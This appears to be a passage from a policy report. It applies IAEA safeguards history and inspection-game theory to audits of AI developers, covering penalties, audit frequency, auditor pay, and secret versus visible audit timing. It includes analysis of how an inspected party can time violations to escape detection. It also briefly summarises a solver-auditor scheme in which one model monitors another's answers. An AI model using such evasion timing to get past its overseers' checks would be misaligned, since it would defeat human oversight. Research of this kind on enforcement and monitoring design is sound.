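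The IAEA often inspected less frequently than its goals implied. Cochran attributes this to limited resources and resistance from member countries. Roberts reports that the amount of material under IAEA safeguards, counted in significant quantities, grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant.

### Undeclared sites in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to inspections covering all its nuclear material. After the Gulf War in 1991, IAEA inspectors with new powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had secretly worked on uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and a weapon design, none of which routine inspections had detected. Carlson and colleagues explain that the IAEA had no procedures for finding a secret programme that had no obvious links to declared facilities. The agency could in principle have demanded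 a special inspection, but it did not know where to look. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspection agreement did not cover.

Roberts believes the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four countries pursued illegal nuclear work, although the detailed evaluations are not public. Its inspectors detected the violations only in North Korea. The IAEA could meet these goals because they applied to declared material. Inspectors could not detect secret work that left no trace at declared sites, however often they visited.

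The IAEA responded mainly by expanding the information it collected and the places it could inspect. From 1993 it developed plans to analyse more information about each country, take environmental samples and make unannounced inspections. Miller reported that sampling particles from surfaces inside enrichment plants had dramatically improved confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium there. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared facilities. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of these visits, but two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the site.

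The wider declarations led South Korea to reveal in 2004, while it was bringing its protocol into force, that its scientists had enriched uranium in unreported experiments as recently as 2000.

### Targets for each country

The IAEA used to apply nearly the same inspection procedures to a given type of facility in every country, and it assumed that any country might have the hidden facilities needed to make weapon parts. It now plans inspections for each country as a whole, and since 2014 it has used a more systematic method for every new plan.

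Analysts first list the plausible paths by which a country could obtain a significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. One path might be to divert used fuel, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant, and convert it to metal at a hidden site. For each path, they then set a detection target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The frequency and thoroughness of inspections depend on these targets, as well as on the country's technical capabilities, its cooperation with inspectors and the IAEA's experience there.

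This approach gives inspectors several chances to detect the same weapons programme. If they had an independent 50% chance of detecting each of the three steps in the example, their chance of detecting at least one would be 87.5%. But some of those detections would come late, so the IAEA still has to consider how much time would remain.

The one-month, three-month and one-year goals have become less prominent but have not disappeared. The IAEA's 2022 glossary no longer has an entry listing them, but it still links the frequency of routine inspections to timeliness goals at all but the smallest facilities. The IAEA also still relies mainly on the older standard criteria in countries for which it has no country-wide plan.

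Country-specific targets are harder for outsiders to check than a published interval, because the IAEA sets them in internal documents. In 2012, Roberts considered the country-level standards rudimentary and feared that they would make verification more political. The IAEA can inspect some facilities less often once it has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and Roberts also saw a risk that a country could earn this status first and divert material afterwards.

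## How penalties and audit probability work together

The IAEA's method for setting inspection frequency doesn't consider what a country would gain from a weapon or lose if caught. Models called inspection games start from these gains and losses. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims first to deter violations, then to detect any that still occur as reliably and quickly as possible. Because these models rely on penalties, they apply only to deliberate violations, not to capability thresholds that a developer crosses without noticing.

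### When a violation stops paying

Suppose that in one period, say a year, a developer decides whether to comply with a rule or violate it. An inspector acting for the public decides whether to audit. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. An undetected violation earns the developer g and costs the public L. An audit costs c and finds an existing violation with probability d, in which case the public avoids the harm and the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty, F. The expected payoffs are:

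| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer: 0; public: −c | Developer: 0; public: 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer: (1 − d)g − dF; public: −c − (1 − d)L | Developer: g; public: −L |

The table does not count the penalty as income for the public.

If the inspector audits with probability a, the chance of discovery is a × d. A violation is then worth (1 − ad)g − adF to the developer, and compliance is worth nothing. The developer does better to comply if

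a × d > g/(g + F).

Sometimes the developer keeps the gain even after discovery. An auditor who uncovers a forbidden training run cannot make the researchers forget what they learned from it. The violation is then worth g − adF, and the condition becomes

a × d > g/F.

For a violation that would earn $100 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed these values:

| Penalty | Gain lost on discovery | Gain kept |
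|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.99 | No audit frequency deters |
| $300 million | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| $900 million | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois, auditors would have to be almost certain to find the violation to deter it. If the developer keeps the gain even after being caught, continuous auditing that finds every violation still cannot deter it, because the developer can pay the fine and be $99 million ahead. The same is true whenever the developer keeps the gain and the penalty F is smaller than the gain g.

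Rearranging the condition gives the penalty that a particular audit schedule needs. When discovery cancels the gain, F must exceed g(1 − ad)/(ad). If an audit is guaranteed every year (a = 1) and d = 0.32, the penalty must exceed $212.5 million to deter a $100 million violation. If the violation is a well-hidden training run and d is only 0.02, the penalty must exceed $4.9 billion.

Darapaneni and colleagues apply a similar condition to Indian data protection law and conclude that detection matters more than the size of the fine. In their example, a company saves 10 crore (100 million) rupees by not complying, and risks a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. It complies if the chance of incurring these losses is above 10/350, or about 3%. Their conclusion depends on the fine being 25 times the gain. Where the fine is a hundredth of the gain, as in the first row of the table,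 better detection achieves little until the penalty rises. Reputational loss could make up part of the difference, but only if customers or investors hear about the violation and care.

### The paradox of penalties

So far the audit probability has been fixed. An inspector who is free to choose each year will audit only if the expected benefit justifies the cost. If the developer violates with probability q, an audit prevents expected harm of qdL and costs c. The inspector is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

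q = c/(dL).

This is the violation rate in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If violations were more common, the inspector would always audit and the developer would stop violating. If they were rarer, the inspector would never audit and the developer would start violating again. The equilibrium audit probability is g/(d(g + F)), which similarly leaves the developer indifferent between violating and complying.

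Suppose an audit costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of detecting a violation (d = 0.5), and an undetected violation costs the public $400 million. The violation rate is then 2/(0.5 × 400), or 1%. If the developer's gain from a violation (g) is $100 million and the penalty (F) is $900 million, the inspector audits in 20% of years. If legislators raise the penalty to $1.9 billion, the inspector audits in 10% of years, but the violation rate is still 1%.

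*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) presents this result, sometimes called the paradox of penalties, as a game between criminals and the police. Heavier penalties discourage offenders at first, but the police respond by patrolling less until offending is worthwhile again. The equilibrium violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits, so cheaper or more accurate audits lower it and larger penalties do not. Late discovery raises it because an audit then prevents less harm. If half the harm has happened before the audit, the rate doubles to 2%.

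The paradox applies only when the penalty is large enough for audits to deter violations. When d is 0.5 and the penalty is $1 million, the developer violates every year even if the inspector audits every year. Raising the penalty to $900 million cuts the violation rate from 100% to 1%. The paradox is therefore a poor argument against raising small fines.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result when each side was unsure of the other's payoffs, and when the players had more than two options. But *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading, particularly for tax evasion, because the payoffs depend on one another. They could do so if, for example, the inspector's agency keeps the fines. The equilibrium violation rate would then be c/(d(L + F)), and a larger penalty would lower it by making audits more profitable. *Does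 Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game using findings mainly from Britain, concludes that severity may affect offending, but that rewarding people who obey the law is a more certain way to reduce it.

### Announcing the audit probability in advance

The inspector can escape the paradox by committing to an audit probability in advance instead of deciding each year whether to audit. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) has the inspector announce the probability before the other party acts. The other party has already promised to obey the rule, so it cannot respond by openly threatening to break it.

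In the example, the inspector would commit to auditing with a probability just above 20%. The developer would then expect to lose by violating, so it would comply every year, even though audits would be about as frequent as before. The public's expected cost would fall from $4 million a year, most of it harm from undetected violations, to about $0.4 million, all of it spent on audits. Raising the penalty to $1.9 billion would again help, because the inspector could commit to a probability just above 10% and halve the cost of the audits.

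At an audit probability of exactly 20%, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that it still complies in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could make compliance strictly better by raising the probability slightly. More generally, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a player who can commit to a strategy does at least as well as in the equilibrium without commitment.

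*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that commits to audit probabilities for many applicants who may lie to obtain benefits. It assumes, more pessimistically, that when several responses are equally good for the applicants, they choose the worst one for the agency. The agency therefore has to audit slightly more than the exact threshold. Even so, raising the penalty or lowering the cost of an audit can never make the agency worse off. By contrast, in the earlier example without commitment, a larger penalty saved the public nothing.

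Once the developer complies, each audit looks like a waste of $2 million. An inspector who could quietly cancel it would be tempted to, and a developer that expected this would break the rules. The commitment to audit works only if the developer believes the audits will take place even after years without a finding.

von Stengel describes one solution, a "roulette wheel" or similar device that decides whether to inspect with a probability the other party can verify. A law that requires audits and pays for them in advance could have a similar effect. Reputation may also be enough. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a permanent inspector facing a population of short-lived potential offenders, and finds that an inspector who looks ahead obtains the same payoff as one who can commit. With only a few frontier developers to inspect, each of them also permanent,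 it is less clear that this would hold.

The commitment must also last. When von Stengel extends the game to several periods with a limited number of inspections, the inspected party complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. If an AI regulator visibly spent its audit budget by September, developers would have the same incentive to violate for the rest of the year.

Committing to a frequency alone is also not enough to keep the chance of discovery steady. Illinois will require an audit every year, which fixes a at about 1, but d still depends on how hard the auditors look. After several clean years, auditors might reasonably decide to interview fewer people and check fewer servers. The chance of discovery would then fall, just as it does when an inspector cancels audits, even though every audit took place on schedule. A credible commitment would also need to set the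 minimum work in each audit.

A regulator that commits to an audit policy in advance gives up some flexibility. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares an enforcer that commits first with one that waits and adjusts its effort to the actual level of violations. Either approach can be better, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other. Waiting may suit violations that the regulator can see without an audit, such as a missing report, but it is of little use against a concealed training run, which the regulator learns about only after an audit has found it.

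### Paying auditors for vigilance

Private auditors have their own reasons to work hard or cut corners. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) shows how paying them a bounty for each violation they find can fail to stop them from cutting corners. In the paper's model, auditors choose whether to invest in high-quality methods, and AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. The government wants thorough audits but cannot directly tell good auditors from bad ones.

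Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. High-quality auditors detected 60% of unsafe companies and low-quality ones detected none. When auditors earned bounties for finding violations, in the long run none invested in better methods, and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. A good auditor deters violations, so it finds none and collects no bounty. It has paid for better methods but earns less than a careless competitor, so it stops investing. The companies notice and return to unsafe development.

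Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that turn out to have missed a violation. They call these payments "vigilant incentives". A good auditor still gets paid when deterrence has worked and the company complies. If a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and careless auditors never find anything, the payment has to exceed $1 million. In the simulations, these payments led many auditors to invest, but some became complacent once companies were behaving safely.

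The scheme depends on the government learning about violations that the auditors missed, perhaps after a public accident. If nobody discovered a training run, a careless auditor's pay would not be cut. The benefits also weakened when Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies to about 10, and there may be even fewer frontier developers.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reaches a related result for AI models in training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for every audit, and pays a further cost if the answer it challenged was good. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

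(audit cost + false-alarm cost)/(reward for a catch + false-alarm cost).

The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula, just as F does not appear in c/(dL). If the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer is 10, an audit costs 1 and false alarms cost nothing, 10% of answers are bad. If a false alarm costs the auditor 2, the share rises to 25%. A larger reward lowers the share but cannot bring it to zero, because an auditor rewarded only for catching bad answers would have no reason to audit if there were none. In equilibrium, the solver can always give good answers and always be audited only if the auditor at least breaks even on auditing good answers. This is close to the argument for vigilant incentives.

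The equilibrium was not generally stable, so the Princeton researchers adjusted the rewards repeatedly as the two models learned. In programming tests with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52%. A legislature cannot revise penalties nearly that often, but a regulator might be able to change auditors' pay each year.

### Limits on large penalties

If the regulator can commit to its policy, the cheapest option in the basic model is a very large penalty with very few audits. In practice, false alarms and several other problems make this less attractive.

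Let f be the probability that an audit of a compliant developer raises a false alarm, and suppose that the developer then pays the full penalty. Compliance now has an expected cost of afF, and the audit probability needed for deterrence becomes

a > g/(d(g + F) − fF).

With g at $100 million, F at $900 million, d at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the inspector has to audit with a probability of 22% instead of 20%. A compliant developer would expect to lose about $9.9 million a year to wrongful penalties. Raising F to $1.9 billion halves the necessary audit probability, but the expected loss is still about $10.5 million because wrongful penalties would be half as common and about twice as large.

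If a second, independent audit with the same error rates had to confirm the first before any penalty, f would fall to 0.0025 and d to 0.25. The expected loss would drop to about $0.9 million a year, but the inspector would have to start audits with a probability of about 40%.

In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, announcing the inspection procedure can lead the inspected party to comply even when false alarms are possible. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, compliance depends on the payoffs and on the chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation. A regulator therefore needs to measure both error rates before it sets a penalty.

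A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If the regulator can collect only $300 million, a $900 million penalty deters no better than a $300 million one, and the chance of discovery has to exceed 0.25 instead of 0.10 to deter a violation. The largest developers could pay much more than $300 million. But a start-up that expects to fail unless it wins the race for the next model may not care whether the fine that bankrupts it is $300 million or $3 billion.

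Regulators and courts may hesitate to impose the largest penalties. Suppose that when a violation is discovered, they would impose a $900 million penalty half the time, but a $3 billion one only a tenth of the time. The expected penalty would fall from $450 million to $300 million, so the larger penalty would deter less. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could shut a powerful company out of the AI market, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced action for anti-competitive behaviour. In most of their simulations, auditors instead slow an offending company to half the speed of a safe one. They find that lenient penalties like this are enough when auditors are good at detecting violations, but that harsher ones are needed otherwise.

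Raising the penalty for one party can backfire when a violation requires two. Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector, a client who offers bribes and an official who may accept them, and found that higher penalties for the client made corruption more likely in equilibrium. This may matter for AI audits if a developer and its auditor could both profit from a dishonest report.

Racing increases g, the gain from a violation. In Bova and colleagues' model, two safe companies are equally likely to win a large prize for reaching a new capability first, but a company that skips safety work develops faster and usually beats a safe competitor. If the prize is worth $1 billion, each safe company's expected winnings are $500 million. A company that cuts corners undetected could raise its expected winnings to nearly $1 billion, so g is close to $500 million. With a penalty of $900 million, the chance of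 discovery then has to exceed about 0.36 to deter the violation.

A developer's gain from a violation may also jump when a new capability appears, long after legislators have set the fine, and the fine may then be too small to deter violations. A penalty that grows with the gain avoids this problem. Das and colleagues cite Chinese export controls, which set fines at five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the exporter's gain equals that turnover and the exporter keeps it, a chance of discovery above 10% to 20% is enough to make the violation unprofitable on average, whatever the size of the export. The gain from an AI violation is harder to measure, since a developer could use an illegally trained model only for its own research and earn no turnover.

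### Rationality and known payoffs

These models build on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and severity of punishment. Most treat a company as one person who maximises expected profit. In a real company, the manager who skips a safety test may win a promotion while the shareholders pay the fine. Bova and colleagues relax the assumption by letting companies learn from their peers, but they still tend to copy the peers that earn the most.

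Das and colleagues also assume that the agency knows what each lie would earn, always recognises a lie when it audits one, and can impose a penalty at least as large as the gain. Their model therefore leaves out cases in which no audit frequency would deter lying. They offer a method for an agency that has to learn, over many rounds, what mix of applicants it faces, but a regulator that audits a few developers once a year would have very few rounds to learn from.

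When the regulator is uncertain about g, the probability of compliance rises gradually with the penalty and the chance of discovery. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be anything from zero to $500 million, and the developer knows it but the regulator does not. With a penalty of $900 million and a 10% chance of discovery, the developer complies if the gain is below $100 million, which has a 20% chance of being true. Doubling the chance of discovery raises the probability of compliance to 45%, while doubling the penalty instead raises it to 40%. A regulator that knows little about the gain can therefore expect some benefit from either change, provided it keeps to its announced schedule.

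The developer's decision depends on the chance of discovery it expects, which may differ from the true one. If it believes d is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, it will estimate that a 25% audit probability gives a 12.5% chance of discovery, when the true chance is 1.25%. The mistaken estimate is high enough to deter a violation worth $100 million under a $900 million penalty. Staff who have been through a few audits will probably have a good idea of what the auditors did not check.

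## When to inspect, and whether to keep the date secret

Two regulators that each audit a developer four times a year can get very different results, depending on when the audits happen and whether the developer can predict the dates. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, mostly for arms control. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* sorts the possible models into 36 types, according to what the inspector wants to achieve, whether inspections can happen at any moment or only on set dates, what each side learns during the year, and which errors inspectors make. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) collects the solutions that exist so far.

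### Before a deadline, or as early as possible

An inspector may want to detect a violation within a critical time, or as early as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger trace both aims to the IAEA's 1972 model agreement.

When there is a critical time, an inspector who is a day late does no better than one who is a year late. Customs officers trying to stop smugglers from crossing a strait, for example, have to catch the boat on the night it sails. An inspector who aims for early detection treats every day of delay as about equally harmful. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, give the example of a factory that saves money by letting waste run into a river, where the damage grows for as long as the pollution lasts.

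A developer's hidden training run may be dangerous mainly once it has finished, so inspectors need to find it before then. If a developer stops monitoring its internal AI agents, the risk grows every week until someone notices, so early detection matters more than meeting a particular deadline. The best inspection schedule for one of these aims can be a poor one for the other.

### Inspections that can run out

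Melvin Dresher published one of the earliest inspection games in 1962 and suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. An inspector has k inspections to spread over n periods, say months. The inspected party, here a developer, can commit one violation, and the inspector catches it only by inspecting in the same month, so the critical time is one month. The developer sees every inspection, so it always knows how many are left.

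The developer scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 if it complies all year. The inspector's score is the negative of the developer's.

Each month of Dresher's game leaves a smaller game of the same kind, so it can be solved backwards from the end. If the inspector has no inspections left, the developer violates safely and scores 1. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining month, the developer complies and scores 0.

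With two periods and one inspection, the developer's scores are:

| | Inspector inspects in period 1 | Inspector waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Developer waits | 1 | 0 |

A developer that waits scores 1 if the inspector has already used the inspection, because no inspection can then happen in period 2. It scores 0 if the inspector has also waited, because the inspection is then certain to happen in period 2.

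Suppose the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability p. Violating in period 1 is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to the developer, and waiting is worth p. The two options are equal at p = 1/3, where each is worth 1/3. At any other p, the developer could pick the better option and expect more than 1/3. In equilibrium the developer also violates in period 1 with probability 1/3. The probability of an undetected violation is then 4/9, of a detected violation 1/9, and of no violation 4/9.

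For n periods and k inspections, the value of the game to the developer is

V(n, k) = C(n−1, k) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With n = 2 and k = 1 this gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3 again.

von Stengel generalises the game so that a detected violation costs the developer b times what an undetected one would earn. Each term C(n, i) in the denominator is then multiplied by b^(k−i). The table gives the value over twelve months for Dresher's case, b = 1, and for b = 9, which corresponds to a $900 million penalty on a $100 million violation.

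| Inspections in twelve months | Value if b = 1 | Value if b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.18 | Less than 0.001 |

These values are average scores, not probabilities of escaping detection. If an undetected violation would earn $100 million, a value of 0.42 means the developer expects to gain $42 million more by violating than by complying, after allowing for the risk of a penalty.

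The value also equals the chance that the inspections run out early. With one inspection and b = 1, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect in December with probability 2/13 and in each earlier month with probability 1/13. A developer that waits for the inspection and then violates succeeds if the inspection happens before December, which has probability 11/13, or about 0.85, and it never risks detection. For the same reason, an inspector with four inspections should hold some back, inspecting in January with probability 0.29 instead of 4/12 (0.33).

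The inspector doesn't need to know whether the developer has already committed a violation undetected. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection probabilities stay the same however many violations the developer plans, provided that the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. The developer's average score does change: with four inspections and b = 1, it rises from 0.42 to about 1.0 if the developer can violate every month and keeps its earlier gains when it is caught later.

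A regulator can avoid running out of inspections by drawing lots separately each month, with no limit on the yearly total. Suppose it commits to an 11% chance of an audit every month, the audits are perfect, and the penalty is nine times the gain from a violation (b = 9). A violation in any month is then worth 0.89 − 9 × 0.11, or −0.10, to the developer, so it does better to comply all year. The regulator carries out an average of 1.3 audits a year. In Dresher's game, two inspections still leave the developer with an expected gain of 0.22. But the regulator must be able to pay for four or more audits in some years, which would happen about 3.5% of the time. If the penalty only equalled the gain, the monthly chance of an audit would have to exceed 50% to deter violations.

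### One secret inspection

The central result on early detection comes from a model that Diamond published in 1982. In the model, a thorough check at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. The inspector also makes one earlier inspection, which finds any violation already under way. The developer doesn't know the date of this inspection and doesn't notice when it happens. The developer times a violation to last as long as possible, and the inspector chooses the inspection date to keep it short.

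If the developer knew the date, the best time to inspect would be the middle of the year. The developer would start a violation on 1 January or just after the inspection, and it would last six months either way.

To find the best secret strategy, let the year run from 0 to 1 and let h(t) be the probability density of the inspection at time t. Suppose the developer is about to start at time s and considers waiting a little longer, by ε. Waiting normally shortens the violation by ε. But with probability h(s)ε the inspection falls within that short wait, and the violation can then last until the end of the year, which adds about 1 − s. The developer has no reason to prefer one starting date to another if these effects cancel:

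h(s)(1 − s) = 1, so h(s) = 1/(1 − s).

The inspection therefore becomes more likely as the year goes on. It falls in January with a probability of about 9% and in July with a probability of about 18%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last possible inspection date, b, satisfies

−ln(1 − b) = 1, or b = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

This is around 19 August. A developer that starts then can continue undetected for 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, until the year ends. The expected time to detection is the same for any earlier starting date and shorter for any later one.

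The inspector cannot get the expected detection time below 4.4 months, because the developer can randomize when it starts. The developer starts immediately with probability 1/e and otherwise picks a random date up to 19 August, with probabilities that keep the expected detection time at 4.4 months or more whatever the inspector does.

Secrecy reduces the expected detection time by about a quarter, from 6 months to 4.4. This reduction depends on how the dates are weighted. If the inspector drew a date evenly from the whole year, a developer that started on 1 January would have six months on average before the inspection, the same as with a known mid-year date.

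Inspectors can't really arrive at any moment. Avenhaus and Krieger note that they might not get in at 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the same problem for a limited number of possible dates. With twelve dates, four weeks apart, the inspector should choose the first with probability 1/12, the second with probability 1/11, and so on up to 1/6 for the seventh. The inspector should choose the eighth with the remaining 18% probability and never choose the last four. The expected detection time is 4.7 months, so a dozen dates give most of the benefit of secrecy. With only three dates, the expected detection time is 5.5 months.

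Diamond also solved the game for more than one secret inspection. With two, the expected detection time falls to 2.6 months. The first inspection takes place between 0 and about 5 months into the year, and the second between about 5 and 9.4 months. A single random draw fixes both dates, for example at 2.6 and 7.8 months. A developer that noticed the first inspection and knew the method could calculate the date of the second.

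### When the developer can see the auditors

Auditors who interview staff and ask for documents are hard to miss. A developer that sees them can wait until they leave.

Suppose there is one visible audit, whose average date is m, as a fraction of the year. The expected detection time is m for a developer that starts on 1 January and 1 − m for one that waits until the auditors leave. At least one of these is half a year or more, so the best the regulator can do is set m at one half. Only the average date matters, so a fixed date works as well as a random one.

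With k visible and perfect audits, the regulator achieves the best expected detection time, 1/(k + 1) of the year, by spacing the audits equally. The table compares this with Diamond's results. For larger numbers of secret audits, his formula is approximately 1/(2k + 2/3).

| Audits before the year-end check | Visible audits: expected detection time | Secret audits: expected detection time |
|---|---|---|
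| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |

When there are many audits, keeping their dates secret almost halves the detection time, but only if the developer never notices the audits. Remote checks of computer logs might go unnoticed. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that if inspections are visible, the inspector does not need to randomise the dates and can publish the schedule.

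These results also assume that the check at the end of the year is certain to detect a violation. Nuclear inspectors can approximate such a check with a full inventory, but AI auditors have nothing comparable for a well-hidden training run. If every audit can miss the violation, the expected time to detect one that starts just after an audit is τ/d, the audit interval divided by the detection probability. With yearly audits and d = 0.32, this is more than three years.

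### Random audits and a critical time

Secrecy can matter much more when there is a deadline for detection. Suppose discovery is useful only within a critical time T of three months, and each audit has a detection probability of 0.8. If the developer knows audits come every six months, it can start a violation just after one and finish before the next, so the chance of detection in time is zero.

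Now suppose that audits come at random at an average rate of μ a month. The chance of an audit in the next week is always the same, regardless of when the last one happened. Only a fraction d of the audits would find the violation, so successful audits arrive at a rate of μd. The chance that none arrives within T is exp(−μdT), and the chance of detection in time is therefore

1 − exp(−μdT).

For a 90% chance of finding the violation, μ must be ln(10)/(0.8 × 3) = 0.96, or about one audit a month. The next table compares random audits with evenly spaced ones whose dates the developer knows. In both cases, the developer starts the violation at the time that suits it best, and each audit has an independent chance of finding it.

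| Audits a year | Known dates: chance of detection within three months | Random dates: chance of detection within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 55% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% |
| 12 | 99% | 91% |

Random dates are better when the regulator cannot carry out an audit within every critical time. When it can, known dates are better, because random audits sometimes leave long gaps. Even with twelve random audits a year, there is a 5% chance that none falls in a given three-month period. The zeros in the table apply only to deliberate violations.

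The advantage of known dates depends on the auditors arriving on time and on the regulator estimating the critical time, T, accurately. With four audits a year, the 80% chance of catching the violation in time falls to zero if the auditors come a few days late. If T turned out to be one month instead of three, eight evenly spaced audits would have no chance of catching the violation in time, while eight randomly timed ones would have a 41% chance.

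A regulator that is unsure about T could combine scheduled and random audits. Four quarterly audits and four random ones would give a 91% chance of detection within three months and a 23% chance within one month. This is slightly worse than eight evenly spaced audits if T is three months, as estimated, but much better if T is one month.

Audits at a constant random rate still work when the developer can see them, because it learns nothing from one visit about when the next will come, and there is no fixed number of audits to run out. Randomising also doesn't delay detection on average compared with a regular schedule that has the same number of visits, if the developer starts just after an audit. The expected detection time is 1/(μd) in both cases. So a regulator that cares about both early detection and a deadline gives up little by randomising, unless its audits are already frequent enough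 to meet the deadline.

### Missed violations

In Diamond's model, the expected detection time with one secret inspection is 1/e of the year if the inspection always catches an existing violation, and e^(−d) of the year if it catches one with probability d. For k visible inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger prove that the expected time is 1/(1 + kd) of the year. With one inspection and d = 0.8, detection takes an average of 5.4 months if the inspection is secret and 6.7 months if it is visible. With d = 0.32, the averages are 8.7 and 9.1 months, so secrecy helps little when an audit will probably miss the violation.

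Imperfect visible audits should also come earlier in the year. Suppose there are two and each has a 50% chance of finding a violation. The best dates are then at three and six months, which leaves a six-month gap before the final check. A developer that starts a violation on 1 January is caught after three months half the time, after six months a quarter of the time, and after twelve months the remaining quarter, for an average of six months. Starting just after either audit also gives an average of six months. With audits at four and eight months, a developer that started on 1 January would be caught after seven months on average.

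For visible audits, the expected detection time depends only on k × d, so a regulator can trade frequency against thoroughness. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a nuclear store with 100 sealed items, three of which a violator would have to falsify. To reduce the expected detection time to 2.9 months, inspectors could check 40 items on each of four visits or 18 items on each of seven. Three visits would not be enough, because even perfect inspections would only reduce it to 3.0 months.

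The seven visits need 126 item checks in total and the four visits need 160. The cheapest schedule depends on the fixed cost of a visit. Four visits are cheapest if that cost equals the cost of checking 30 items, five if it equals the cost of checking 10, and seven if it equals the cost of checking 5. AI audits probably have a high fixed cost, since each one requires auditors to get access to secure systems. That favours fewer, more thorough visits, as long as they still meet any critical time.

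### False alarms

False alarms have little effect on detection time. Rothenstein and Zamir extend Diamond's game to one secret inspection that may raise a false alarm or miss a violation. After a false alarm, the developer knows the inspection is over and starts violating at once. Even so, with d = 0.8, a 20% false-alarm rate raises the expected detection time only from 5.4 to 5.5 months.

False alarms matter more for deterrence. In Avenhaus and Krieger's models, the developer gains steadily from a violation until the inspector detects it, then incurs a penalty. A false alarm also harms the developer, even though further investigation always clears it of wrongdoing.

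If a violation earns $10 million a month and the only check is at year-end, the penalty has to exceed $120 million to deter it. Adding one perfect visible audit reduces the minimum penalty to $60 million, and adding one perfect secret audit instead reduces it to $44 million. If the audit has only an 80% chance of detecting the violation, the figures are $67 million for a visible audit and $54 million for a secret one. A 5% chance of a false alarm that costs the developer $20 million raises either figure by less than $1 million.

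The effect is larger when audits are weak and false alarms are expensive. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, a violation would earn the developer 110 units if it lasted the whole period, the penalty is 20, and a false alarm costs 10. Each audit has a 20% chance of finding a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The developer expects to do better by violating, however many visible audits there are, because additional audits make a violation less profitable but also make compliance more expensive through false alarms.

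A regulator can choose the false-alarm rate by adjusting how much evidence its auditors need before they raise an alarm. In another of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, a false alarm harms the developer a little more than half as much as the penalty does, and the developer complies only when the false-alarm rate is neither too low nor too high. They recommend that the inspector announce the lowest false-alarm rate that deters violations. They caution that nobody has applied this method in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' gains and losses.

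### What surprise costs

Sanborn, whose 2001 work on nuclear inspections Avenhaus and Krieger cite, wrote that random inspections are intuitively appealing but substantially difficult to carry out and a burden on plant operators. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* reported in 2010 that the IAEA was nevertheless replacing some of its scheduled visits with unannounced ones. The study left out schedules in which inspectors choose each date as the year goes on, because inspection agencies would have considerable trouble organising them.

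Random dates also require spare staff. Suppose a regulator audits five developers, each about once a month, and each audit takes one team a week. On a regular schedule, two teams could do all the work. If the dates were random and independent, the regulator would need three or more teams at once about 11% of the time. With only two teams, it would have to postpone some audits, and a developer that knew both teams were busy elsewhere could break the rules in the meantime without risking an audit.

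The developer also needs staff available to let the auditors in, explain the systems and answer questions, possibly in the week of a major release. Embedded assessors avoid some of these problems because they are already inside the company and can decide on the day which records to examine, although the company may be able to see which files they open.

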